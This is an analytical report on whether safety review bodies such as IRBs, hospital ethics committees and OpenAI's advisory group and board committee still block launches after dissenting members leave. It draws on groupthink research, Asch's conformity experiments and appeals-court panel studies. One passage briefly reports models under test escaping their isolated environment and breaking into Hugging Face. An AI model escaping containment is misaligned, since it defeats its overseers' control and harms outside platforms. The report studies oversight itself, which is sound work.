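# How losing dissenters affects a safety review body's willingness to block a launch

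## What safety review bodies do and what it means to lose a dissenter

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, shortly after the company dismissed them as safety researchers. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The case raises the question of whether a safety review can still end in a refusal once the people most willing to object have gone.

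A safety review body is a group inside an organisation that checks whether a planned launch or decision is safe before it goes ahead. Hospitals, banks, space agencies and AI companies all have them for much the same reason. The people who propose something have usually promised to deliver it by a certain date, and the organisation wants a second judgement from people who haven't made that promise. In this report, "launch" means anything under review, such as a clinical trial, a rocket or a new AI model.

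A safety review body can approve a launch, approve it with conditions such as fewer users or extra monitoring, delay it until somebody has met a condition, or block it. In practice, delays and blocks are hard to separate. A delay is effectively a block if nobody can meet its condition, and a blocked project may come back a year later in safer form, so that people remember the block as a delay. A count of how often a body has said no should therefore include delays and the heavier conditions as well as blocks.

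How much this matters depends on the body's powers. An advisory body can only recommend. A binding body's refusal stops the launch unless someone whose authority to overrule it is on record deliberately does so.

### Four kinds of review body and what each can stop

A hospital ethics committee considers hard cases in patient care, such as a patient's refusal of treatment. In the United States, Britain and most other countries, it only advises, and the clinicians decide (Paz, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026, *From statutory mandate to institutional integration*). Israel, which the paper examines, is an exception. A 1996 law lets committees there issue binding decisions in a few defined situations, such as whether to treat a competent patient against the patient's wishes or withhold information from a patient. On anything else, they only advise. A committee must meet to use its binding power,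 but at 13 of the 42 Israeli institutions with usable figures, the statutory committee held no meetings between 2019 and 2021.

Ethics committees are different from research review boards, which are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, though people often confuse the two. *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* (Danis, Fox and colleagues, 2021) estimated from a national survey that 97% of American hospitals have an ethics programme, but only about one programme in eight covers research. That work normally belongs to the IRB, whose refusal is binding. Under the federal rule for research on human subjects (US health department (HHS), *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018), a board can approve a study, require changes, disapprove it, and later suspend or end its approval. Officials of the institution may turn down a study that the board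 has approved, but may not approve one that the board has not approved. Boards have the same powers over research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, under *IRB Functions and Operations* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

An IRB's power to block research has limits. Under the health department's rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so an IRB should not stop a safe experiment because of what others might do with the results. Approval can also be easier than disapproval, because a single experienced reviewer can approve some minimal-risk research on the board's behalf, but only a convened meeting can disapprove it.

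A corporate risk committee is a board committee, most familiar from banking, that oversees how managers measure and limit the company's risks. It works mostly through policies and limits, and can hold back a whole line of business by refusing to raise a limit. It usually doesn't review individual product launches unless the board has asked it to.

AI companies have borrowed from all of these. OpenAI has a staff group, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which assesses a model's risks and safeguards and advises management. It also has a board committee at the nonprofit that controls the company, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures, including halting a release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's authority beyond releases is less clear because OpenAI has not published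 what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) has pointed out.

The SAG is about as clear a case of an advisory body as one could ask for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, the group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough and then has three courses open to it. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards wanting and recommend other conditions or stronger safeguards. A flat refusal is not on the list, though repeated requests for more evidence could come close to one if management chose to wait. Management need not wait. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group's participation; in OpenAI's words, the SAG cannot "filibuster". (That is the April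 2025 text. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.)

An IRB member who has doubts about a study can help block it just by withholding a vote, but a SAG member who has doubts about a launch has to persuade someone else. A study needs votes from a majority of the IRB members present, so it can't start if the vote is tied or a few abstentions leave it short of a majority. If the SAG can't agree, its chair can decide, or leadership can launch anyway.

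### Staff groups and board committees

A safety review body can be a staff group or a board committee, and either kind can be advisory or have binding authority. Members of a staff group are employees who know the product and the tests and can follow a project from week to week, but their careers depend on the managers whose plans they review. Members of a board committee are directors, whom the chief executive ordinarily cannot dismiss, so they can object more freely. However, they work part-time and rely on others for information.

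OpenAI's committee shows the second difficulty. Company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which also promises regular contact with the safety and security teams. Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff to oversee the company. Such staff may exist without appearing in public documents, but either way, part-time directors who cannot run a test themselves have to rely on somebody who can.

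### Who counts as a dissenter, and how one is lost

In this report, a dissenter is a member of a review body, or a person who informs it, who is more willing than the others to object to a launch and voices those objections. This excludes people who keep serious doubts to themselves and people who constantly speak up in favour of launching. The term is relative, so the most cautious member of a reckless committee is its dissenter, even if the same person would seem relaxed on another committee.

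The definition also does not imply that the dissenter is right. A member who objects to every launch does not help colleagues tell the dangerous ones from the rest, and losing that member may do little harm. The harm comes from losing someone who would have objected to a dangerous launch and might have changed the outcome.

Resignation is the most visible way to lose a dissenter. The person may explain publicly why they left or may only mention new opportunities.

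The second way to lose a dissenter is removal, which can be less visible than a dismissal. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whom to reappoint. Management can therefore drop a dissenting member by letting the term lapse, without giving a reason. Most terms lapse for reasons unrelated to dissent, so it is hard to tell when a lapse was a removal.

Dissenters can also be lost through reassignment. They stay with the employer, but their new work no longer brings them near the decision, or the team through which they spoke no longer exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had handed responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) included both that account and the company's denial that it had disbanded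 its preparedness team. A spokesperson said the team's research leaders all reported to the head of safety. The two accounts could both be true. Whether a dissenter was lost depends on whether the people who used to raise objections still see the evidence in time to raise them.

Finally, a dissenter can stay on the body, and even attend every meeting, but stop objecting. Korbak and colleagues fear this for the coworkers they left behind at OpenAI. They are interested parties, and a public letter cannot establish how many people there now keep quiet. But the mechanism they describe is plausible. Because one dismissal may silence several people who keep their jobs, a count of departures can understate the loss of dissent. It can also overstate the loss, since a dissenter's successor may be just as sceptical.

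### Losing a vote and losing the evidence

A review body can lose a member who votes or a staff member who gives the voters evidence. These losses affect the body in different ways, and most departures reported in the news from AI companies have been of the second kind.

When a voting member leaves, both the vote count and the discussion before the vote may change. Insiders can see the loss fairly easily because the seat is empty until a successor fills it, and an outsider with access to good minutes can compare the votes before and after. HHS requires American research boards to keep minutes that show how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and that summarise the disputed issues and how the board resolved them. Few companies publish similar records.

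Losing an informant changes the evidence a review body sees, but not who votes. The way evidence reaches OpenAI's two bodies suggests how. Staff first run automated capability tests on a model. They compile the results, with any observations that should affect how to read them, into a report for the SAG, which may ask for deeper testing. If the model looks dangerous enough to need special safeguards, a second report covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and what the evidence leaves uncertain. The SAG then makes its recommendation to leadership, and leadership briefs the board committee.

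Suppose a researcher thinks that one of the tests understates what the model can do. The best place to record that doubt is among the observations in the first report. If the researcher has left and nobody else shares the doubt, or nobody cares to write it down, the report omits it. Members who would have objected if they had read about it then approve in good faith. Directors later in the process are even less likely to notice the omission, because they read a summary of a recommendation based on the report.

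This is why a wave of departures can leave a committee's formal powers intact but less useful, and why the damage is difficult to prove. Evidence also fails to reach committees for other reasons, even when no one has left. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it, and the public does not know whether anyone told the board committee about earlier containment failures. A committee may raise no objection because its informants have left or because they misjudged what they saw.

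Organisations can build in substitutes for informants. Under the OpenAI framework, any employee can raise a concern about a breach of the policy or ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation (with limits for highly sensitive material). The SAG may also seek outside experts' opinions on the evidence. These provisions matter more once informants have left, provided somebody uses them. The three researchers dismissed in October were informants in this sense. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the third was a programme manager on the safety team.

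### What to check, and in what order

Once we know what a body has the power to stop, we can look at three properties that affect whether it will still use that power after a dissenter leaves.

The first thing to check is the body's membership: who is left, who took the vacant place, and whether any of them would plausibly object to a launch that the others favour. The check has to cover the staff who write the reports as well as the people who vote on them. It comes first because it is the easiest, often requiring only a list of names and some knowledge of what those people have said and done, and because protecting objectors achieves little if there are no objectors.

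The reporting line determines whom a body or officer answers to, and who appoints, pays and can remove them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its advisory group and also makes the decision on which the group advises. In Israel, the health ministry's director-general is supposed to appoint the hospital committees, which puts the choice outside the hospital, but Paz and colleagues found that only about 81% of the statutory committees had received that formal appointment. A charter or organisation chart will usually show the reporting line, but actual practice may differ.

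The last thing to assess is dissent tolerance, which is how far people can object without losing standing, access or their job. Nearly every organisation says it welcomes objections, so the evidence has to come from what happened to the people who made them rather than from documents. This evidence takes longer to gather and is easier to misread, so it makes sense to find out first who is still there to object and who has the power to punish them for it.

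## What groupthink theory predicts and how well it has been tested

Groupthink is the best-known account of how a group of capable people comes to approve something it should have refused. The American psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971, set it out in a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. In his account, members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. If he was right, a review body that has lost its dissenters should be more prone to this, because the people most likely to challenge an easy agreement have gone. But the theory is much more popular than it is well tested, and some parts have held up far better than others.

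### Janis's chain of causes

Janis began with the conditions that make groupthink likely, which he called antecedents. The main one is cohesion, or how strongly members want to belong to the group and stay on good terms with one another. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes a model in which groupthink requires at least moderate cohesion, but cohesive groups don't always develop it.

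Four more antecedents are faults in the group's organisation: it has little contact with outside opinion (insulation), its leader pushes a favoured solution, it lacks rules for working methodically through a decision, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. The rest are sources of stress. An outside threat may leave members with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's, or a recent failure, a very hard problem or a moral dilemma may have lowered their confidence.

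Under these conditions, members start to seek agreement for its own sake, and Janis listed eight symptoms of this. Members feel invulnerable and take the group's morality for granted. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake the resulting silence for unanimity, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information.

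The symptoms lead to seven defects in the decision process. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't re-examine the option it prefers or reconsider the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, reads what it finds selectively, and makes no contingency plans. Janis claimed only that these defects make success less likely, since luck also affects the outcome.

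### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and supported by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after a series of meetings with senior advisers, and Janis wanted to know how such an able group had let it go ahead.

Janis answered that advisers with doubts did not press them. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, put his objections to Kennedy in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter further. In Janis's terms, Schlesinger censored himself and Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard. Schlesinger stayed in the group, but its discussions went largely without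 his dissent, and the other members could take the lack of open opposition for agreement.

Roderick Kramer, a scholar of organisations, returned to the case in 1998 with declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics and understated that of politics. In Kramer's account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and above all wanted to avoid a political loss and damage to his reputation. If so, one more outspoken sceptic might have changed little, because military objections did not address the president's political worries. The two accounts are partly compatible, because politics could explain why Kennedy wanted to go ahead and groupthink could explain why so few people tried to stop him. But Kramer's account gives reason not to assume that an advisory body's silence decided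 the outcome, since its members might have objected loudly and still lost.

Clark McCauley, a psychologist, re-examined Janis's cases to see whether members had come to believe in each decision or had only gone along with it in public. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's (1998) review of the research, McCauley found signs of public compliance without private agreement in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, and of genuine acceptance in the other four groupthink decisions. Either could presumably happen in a review body. If it became safer to object, members who were only complying might voice their objections, but members who had persuaded themselves would no longer have objections to voice.

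### What should happen when the dissenters go

Janis wrote about governments choosing policies and did not discuss review bodies that lose members, so any prediction about them is an extension of the theory. Suppose a body has ten members and the three readiest to object resign. The seven who remain are probably more alike in their views. If the three who left also used to consult outside specialists, the body is now more insulated. If meetings have become more pleasant, it may also be more cohesive. Three antecedents of groupthink would then be stronger, even though the chair and the rules of procedure have not changed.

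The model then predicts that the body will consider fewer alternatives, such as a smaller release or another month of tests, and consult fewer outside experts. It also predicts that members who still have doubts will keep them to themselves more often.

A review body that loses its dissenters should also block fewer launches, but only if the remaining members lean towards launching, an assumption that isn't part of Janis's theory. The theory is about premature agreement, and a group can agree prematurely on a refusal. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) notes that discussion tends to push a group further in whichever direction it already leans, towards risk or towards caution. The remaining members will often lean towards launching once the most sceptical have left, but if the remaining seven are cautious, losing three even more cautious members may not change the body's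 decisions.

The effect on cohesion is even harder to predict. The remaining members may grow closer after a quiet retirement, but a bitter departure may leave them hardly speaking. Cohesion, the theory's central antecedent, would then fall, and the theory would predict less groupthink. The prediction depends partly on whether cohesion means liking the other members or wanting to stay in the group. Bertram Raven, who studied the Nixon White House during Watergate, found that its members often disliked one another but badly wanted to stay. A bitter departure could likewise make the remaining members of a review body trust each other less but hold on to their places more tightly.

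### What the historical cases support

Esser's review describes a study of 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, in which Herek, Janis and Huth scored American presidents and their advisers for the seven defects. The more defects they found, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. This supports the theory's last step, from a poor process to a poor result, but not the earlier steps. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, built on that work to look for the origins of the defects. Faulty decision making was associated with the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or of methodical procedure, but not with similarity among members or a recent failure.

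Esser considered the study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) the most rigorous of the case studies. It examined ten decisions, seven that Janis had analysed and three that he had suggested as candidates. The researchers used books and articles about each decision to perform a Q-sort, in which a rater ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the case. They then compared each ranking with the one that a perfect example of groupthink would produce. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications, five as groupthink and two as careful decisions. Of the three new cases, British appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted the groupthink pattern and two American military rescues did not. When Tetlock and colleagues tested the causal links, faults of structure and procedure strongly predicted the pressure to agree, but cohesion and a stressful situation barely did.

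Two rescue operations had embarrassing outcomes even though the decision makers behaved more like careful deliberators than like victims of groupthink. One was the 1975 operation to recover the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the other was the failed 1980 attempt to free American hostages in Iran. A launch that goes wrong is therefore poor evidence of groupthink in the body that approved it.

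In McCauley's analysis, the antecedents fit even Janis's own examples only loosely. All eight groups were cohesive and under external threat, including the two that decided well, so neither condition distinguished good decisions from bad. Aldag and Fuller counted the other six antecedents as present in 21 of 36 possible instances across the six groupthink decisions and in 5 of 12 across the two careful ones. Without Watergate, which had all six, the first figure falls to 15 of 30.

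The antecedent of groupthink that matters most here is similarity among members, because a sceptic's departure affects it so directly. The case studies disagree about its importance. McCauley ranked it with insulation and a leader who promotes a solution as the best predictors of groupthink, whereas Schafer and Crichlow found no correlation. Neither result quite settles the matter for a review body, because Janis meant similarity in social background and ideology. A committee of engineers, lawyers and doctors from five countries could be varied in both and still have no member willing to hold up a launch. Similarity is also a concern for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on groupthink. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, points out that people with the same experience and evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so pooling their judgements corrects fewer errors.

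All these studies share a weakness, which is that the people who wrote the histories knew how the decisions had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision failed will infer that the group made it badly.

### What the experiments found

Experiments can give the same decision to groups with different leaders, which historical case studies can't do. Matie Flowers (1977) trained the leaders of four-person student groups either to invite discussion or to press for their own solution. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and each had to deal with a crisis at a school. Groups whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

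Carrie Leana (1985) gave groups 20 minutes to choose which employees a company should lay off. Some groups were strangers, and others had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Groups with directive leaders again proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to adopt the leader's choice while privately agreeing with it less. Cohesion also had an effect this time, but contrary to Janis's prediction, the strangers held back more information than the classmates.

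Callaway and Esser's *Groupthink* (1984) supports Janis's theory somewhat more. They told some groups that their members were compatible and others that they were not, and gave only some of the groups instructions for considering all the options. At first they found no significant effects. When they regrouped the data by how cohesive members said their group had been, moderately cohesive groups made the best decisions, while highly cohesive groups without the instructions tended to make the worst decisions and disagreed least. Janis would expect this pattern, but it deserves less weight because they chose this analysis after the first one found no significant effects.

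*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992) reports the clearest laboratory sign of bad decisions under Janis's conditions. The researchers put 180 students into 60 groups of three and asked them how to fix a slow assembly line. They created cohesion by giving groups a shared name and having members list what they had in common. They created threat by telling groups that a camera was recording them and that trainers would show the tapes of badly functioning groups in classes. On a seven-point scale of solution quality, groups with both cohesion and threat averaged 2.39, compared with 3.87 for threat alone and 3.4 for cohesion alone. The difference between groups with cohesion alone and groups with both was not statistically significant.

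The groups with neither did just as badly, at 2.32. Turner and colleagues link this to Janis's remark that members of loosely bound groups may treat a decision as a bargaining match. So even if a bitter departure reduces cohesion, it may not improve the body's decisions. Members who no longer feel they belong together might haggle over conditions instead of asking whether the product is safe.

Cohesive groups in Leana's experiment also reported less self-censorship. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari found the same in 1986 in student teams playing a management game. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and members of a group with a groupthink problem may not notice it. But Leana could also observe who shared information and who withheld it, and people plausibly find it easier to contradict colleagues who like them. On this evidence, friendliness among a review body's members is not a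 reason to suspect groupthink.

Moorhead and Montanari also ran the only laboratory study of insulation in Esser's review. Insulated teams discussed fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they consulted experts more often than the other teams. This fits poorly with the prediction that a body that has become insular will stop consulting outsiders.

Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, and those on leadership gave the most consistent results. Four found that leaders who pushed a solution or had a strong need for power narrowed the discussion, and a fifth had mixed results. On balance, the evidence on procedure supported the theory, while the evidence on cohesion gave it little or no support. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine experiments and found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though their data suggested some harm in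 large groups held together by personal liking.

### Tests of the whole model

Until 2000, researchers had tested Janis's model only in pieces. *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables* (Park, 2000) measured all 24 of the model's variables in 64 four-person groups, using videotapes of their discussions to code what members said. Only two of the 23 predicted relationships held. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), a sceptical retrospective, reports that seven others were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests at the usual threshold, so nine is too many to dismiss as noise, but most of the nine contradict the theory.

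The best defence of Janis against Park's result is that Park assembled the groups for the experiment. Their members had met that afternoon, so they had no shared history to protect and no careers at stake. Aldag and Fuller had made a similar complaint about the earlier experiments, all of which used students and hypothetical or simulated decisions. Such objections weaken the evidence against the theory but do not support it.

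In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies about a crisis that each team had recently faced. Six of Janis's symptoms split into two clusters. The first consisted of pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away warnings. Teams that reported more of these symptoms also reported more defective decision making (a correlation of 0.44), but the cluster had no significant link with performance. The second consisted of feelings of invulnerability, unanimity and moral rightness, and teams that reported more of these also reported better performance (0.47).

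The numbers are small, and the teams rated themselves. Choi and Kim also made the split after seeing the data, and the second cluster was not a reliable scale. Still, the result suggests looking at a review body's pressure on objectors separately from its team spirit, although Janis's model combines the two.

### Is it one condition at all?

Aldag and Fuller also object to starting from famous failures and looking for signs of groupthink. They argue that this cannot show what causes failures, because the researchers have not checked how often the same signs accompany successes. Even the finding about leadership is less impressive than it looks, because a leader who promotes one solution and discourages discussion of others has, almost by definition, produced an incomplete survey of alternatives. The finding is still useful for assessing a review body, since it is easy to check whether the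 chair announces a preference at the start of a meeting.

Robert Baron criticised the theory on different grounds in 2005, arguing that the symptoms were real and very common but that Janis had been wrong about where to find them. On Baron's "ubiquity" model, ordinary groups can show them without intense cohesion, a crisis or a domineering leader, as long as members identify with the group, the group has a recognisable leaning, and individuals doubt their ability to reach a good answer alone. A great many committees routinely meet these conditions. If Baron is right, self-censorship on a review body after a resignation doesn't show that the resignation caused it, and one would have to know how much there was before.

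There are few newer tests. *In no uncertain terms*, a 2023 paper, found that when uncertainty was low, cohesion did not affect how groups explored their options or made decisions. This leaves open what happens in the uncertain cases that review bodies mostly get. In one of its experiments, groups in which no leader emerged seemed to decide worse, so the trouble with directive leaders is probably not leadership itself. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (2022), a study of intensive care teams for newborn babies, found no evidence in earlier research that groupthink is a single condition. It suggests looking at both who is in a group and what practices the group uses for sharing different views, since one can change without the other.

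None of these studies removed the dissenters from a working group to see what the group did next. The ratings below therefore reflect how well the evidence supports the mechanism behind each prediction.

1. A chair who pushes a preferred outcome will narrow the discussion, whoever else has left. Well supported, by experiments and historical cases alike.
2. A body without a methodical procedure will agree too early. Mixed. The historical cases support this strongly and the experiments less consistently.
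3. A body that has lost its dissenters will consider fewer alternatives. Mixed. Insulation had this effect in one experiment, but studies disagree about similarity among members.
4. The remaining members will censor themselves more because they have become closer. Weak. Three experiments found less self-censorship in cohesive groups.
5. The body will consult fewer outside experts. Weak. The one experiment on insulation found the reverse.
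6. The body will block fewer launches. Weak, because researchers have hardly tested it and it holds only if the remaining members already lean towards approval.

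## How to estimate what a dissenter's departure does to a vote

When a dissenter leaves, the committee loses one vote for blocking a launch, and the remaining members may also become less willing to vote that way. The lost vote is easy to count, but the effect on the remaining members is harder to estimate. An older series of experiments removed a dissenter from a group partway through, which none of the groupthink studies did.

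### Taking away an ally

Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes an experiment with a far simpler task than reviewing a launch. Groups of seven to nine male students looked at a line on a card and took turns saying aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one student in each group were secretly working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds, these students all gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject had to agree with them or contradict them.

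People judging alone get fewer than 1% of these comparisons wrong, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority accepted its wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave way, while some gave way on nearly every round. The error rate rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little to it. A lone sceptic may therefore feel about as much pressure on a committee of five as on a committee of fifteen.

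Asch then gave the student a partner who answered truthfully, and errors fell to a quarter of the earlier rate, or about 9%. Errors still fell to 9% even when the partner chose a line further off than the majority's. So a member who objects to nearly everything may be more useful than their record suggests, because their objections make it easier for someone else to raise a good one.

In two further versions, the student lost the partner after six rounds. In one, the partner went over to the majority. Until then, 18 of the 27 students had made no errors, but once the partner switched, they went along with the majority about as often as students who had never had an ally. Asch suspected that the desertion itself had caused some of these errors, so in the other version the partner left the room instead, having mentioned an appointment with the dean beforehand. Errors rose in that version too,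 but by less.

On a review body, the deserter corresponds to a dissenter who stays and starts voting with everyone else, and the partner with the appointment corresponds to one who resigns. If the result carries over, a dissenter who gives up weakens a like-minded colleague's resistance more than one who leaves. The comparison is loose because the partner had an innocent reason for going and nobody took the empty seat. If a dissenter were dismissed after an argument about safety, the others would learn something about what happens to objectors. If management replaces a dissenter with someone who agrees with the majority, the remaining sceptic faces one more opponent, which is closer to what happened when the partner switched.

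In another variant, the majority began by answering correctly and then broke away gradually, until the student was alone on the sixth round. The student almost always answered independently as long as anyone was on their side, and conformity jumped only when the last ally had gone. Losing a sceptic may therefore change a committee's vote less when it goes from three sceptics to two than when it goes from two to one.

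Asking the remaining members whether a departure has affected them may not help much. In Asch's conformity experiments, students who had a partner against the majority liked him and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was why they had held out. Those who gave way to the majority all underestimated how often they had done it.

### How far line-judging resembles committee work

The basic result has held up well, though at a somewhat lower level. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) cite a pooled analysis by Bond and Smith in which 44 close replications had an average error rate of 25%. *Conformity*, a review of the replications by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that the effect shrank over time across Bond and Smith's full collection of 133 studies. In their own experiment, Franzen and Mader recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and found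 an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and found conformity of 38%, so the effect extends to questions that people can't settle by looking.

These figures mostly concern a lone person against a unanimous majority. There is much less evidence on departing partners. Asch reports the number of students only for the version with the deserter, which had just 27.

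Accounts of these experiments also usually make people sound less independent than they were. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, points out that about 68% of answers given under pressure were independent. A review body whose only remaining sceptic held out two times in three would still hear many objections.

A bigger difficulty is that the students' situation had little in common with a committee's. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes a session of about 20 minutes in which the majority had instructions not to argue with the student, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers. Members of a review body argue for weeks, sometimes with people who influence their pay. Arguing gives an isolated sceptic a chance to win someone over, which the students never had, but a risk to one's pay is a much stronger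 reason to keep quiet than mild embarrassment in a classroom.

The students could also see the right answer, whereas nobody can tell that a launch is unsafe just by looking at it. That uncertainty may change how people respond to stakes. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, described by Franzen and Mader, a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. The experiment had only 90 participants, and other studies of the same question have conflicting results. Still, safety reviews are hard and a lot depends on them, so one shouldn't assume that high stakes will make members more independent.

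Giving way is sometimes reasonable. The majority in the classroom gave wrong answers on purpose, but in a real committee, four competent colleagues who see no problem are some evidence that there isn't one, and a sceptic who ignores them will often be wrong. The experiments support an ordering, though their percentages don't transfer to real committees. People object most readily when they have an ally, less readily when the ally has left, and least readily when the ally has changed sides.

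### When each member knows something different

Members of a review body rarely all have the same information. One has read the test results, another knows the customers, and a third remembers what went wrong last time. Psychologists call this a hidden profile if each person's share of the evidence points to the wrong choice and only the combined evidence points to the right one. An unsafe launch can fit this pattern when members each have a different small worry, none of which is enough on its own to justify a block.

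Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested what disagreement does in these conditions. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full evidence, one candidate was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups each member received only part of the evidence, selected so that the best candidate appeared to have three good points and three bad, and each rival four good and two bad. Members studied their material, noted their preferred candidate, and then met to reach a unanimous decision.

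The researchers put the groups together according to those first preferences, with these results:

- Where all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups found the right one (7%).
- Where members disagreed but none of them preferred the right candidate, 12 of 46 groups found it (26%).
- Where members disagreed and one of them preferred the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups found it (62%).
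- Where every member had the full evidence, all 19 groups chose correctly.

A member who was right from the start made a large difference. But disagreement also helped when everyone started out wrong, apparently because it kept people talking. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available evidence, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one group that agreed from the outset, the members said whom they preferred, found that they had all chosen the same person, and stopped without mentioning any evidence.

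For a review body, this suggests checking whether the remaining members still disagree after a dissenter leaves, because the loss may then be smaller than it looks. If the dissenter was right about a dangerous launch and the others still disagree among themselves, even for poor reasons, the relevant comparison is between 62% and 26%. If the others now all agree, it is between 62% and 7%.

These figures probably make the benefit look more certain than it is. The difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant. The researchers could not assign people to prefer the right candidate, so students who preferred that candidate on partial evidence may have been better judges to begin with. Earlier results were also mixed. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, Stasser and Titus, whose 1985 study began this line of research, expected conflict to help, but only 12% of their groups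 with conflicting information chose correctly, compared with 24% of those without. In a 2002 experiment, a lone dissenter raised the rate only from 0% to 5%. The 2006 study controlled members' preferences more closely than either of these, which is a reason to prefer its result but not to treat it as settled.

The experiment may also understate the loss in one respect. Even the groups that agreed had all the evidence in the room and merely failed to talk about it, whereas a departing informant may take some of it away. (The students' disagreements were authentic. Whether a devil's advocate would have done as well is a separate question.)

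### Appeals judges with and without a colleague from the other party

The US federal appeals courts offer a test on real decisions. Panels of three judges decide most cases by majority vote, and the courts assign judges to cases more or less at random. Whatever makes someone leave a review body may also affect how the remaining members vote, but whether a judge sits on a given panel is largely a matter of chance.

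In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Cross and Tiller used these panels to test whether one judge who disagrees can keep the other two to the rules. They studied decisions from 1991 to 1995 in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C., dealt with the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule then in force that courts should accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They classed judges as liberal or conservative by the party of the president who had appointed them, then picked out the cases in which following the rule meant upholding a policy that the panel's majority would presumably dislike.

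In those cases, panels of three judges from the same party followed the rule 33% of the time (7 of 21 cases), compared with 62% (47 of 76) for panels with one judge from the other party. The other two judges could always outvote the lone judge, so that judge's vote alone cannot explain the difference. Cross and Tiller call it a whistleblower effect. A minority judge can write a dissent that exposes the majority to reversal by a higher court, or can make colleagues notice that they are bending the rule. They thought fear of reversal could not fully explain the effect, because the Supreme Court reviews few cases and because Republican majorities often upheld liberal policies even though the Court was fairly conservative at the time.

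If this mechanism is right, a dissenter on a safety body needs a written standard to hold the others to, as the lone judge had in legal doctrine. A member can use a published threshold this way if the model has crossed it, but cannot do the same with unease alone.

The result is shaky, however. If three of the 21 cases had gone the other way, the 33% would have moved by 14 points. When the researchers included all the cases and allowed for other influences, the effect of having a united panel shrank to 17 points and was only marginally significant. Two decades later, Barnett, Boyd and Walker studied the same doctrine in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018) and found no statistically significant whistleblower or panel effects. Their dataset was the most comprehensive on the subject to date, according to a summary on the law blog Notice & Comment. Their non-significant result is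 a good reason not to base an estimate on the jump from 33% to 62%, though it doesn't prove that lone judges have no influence.

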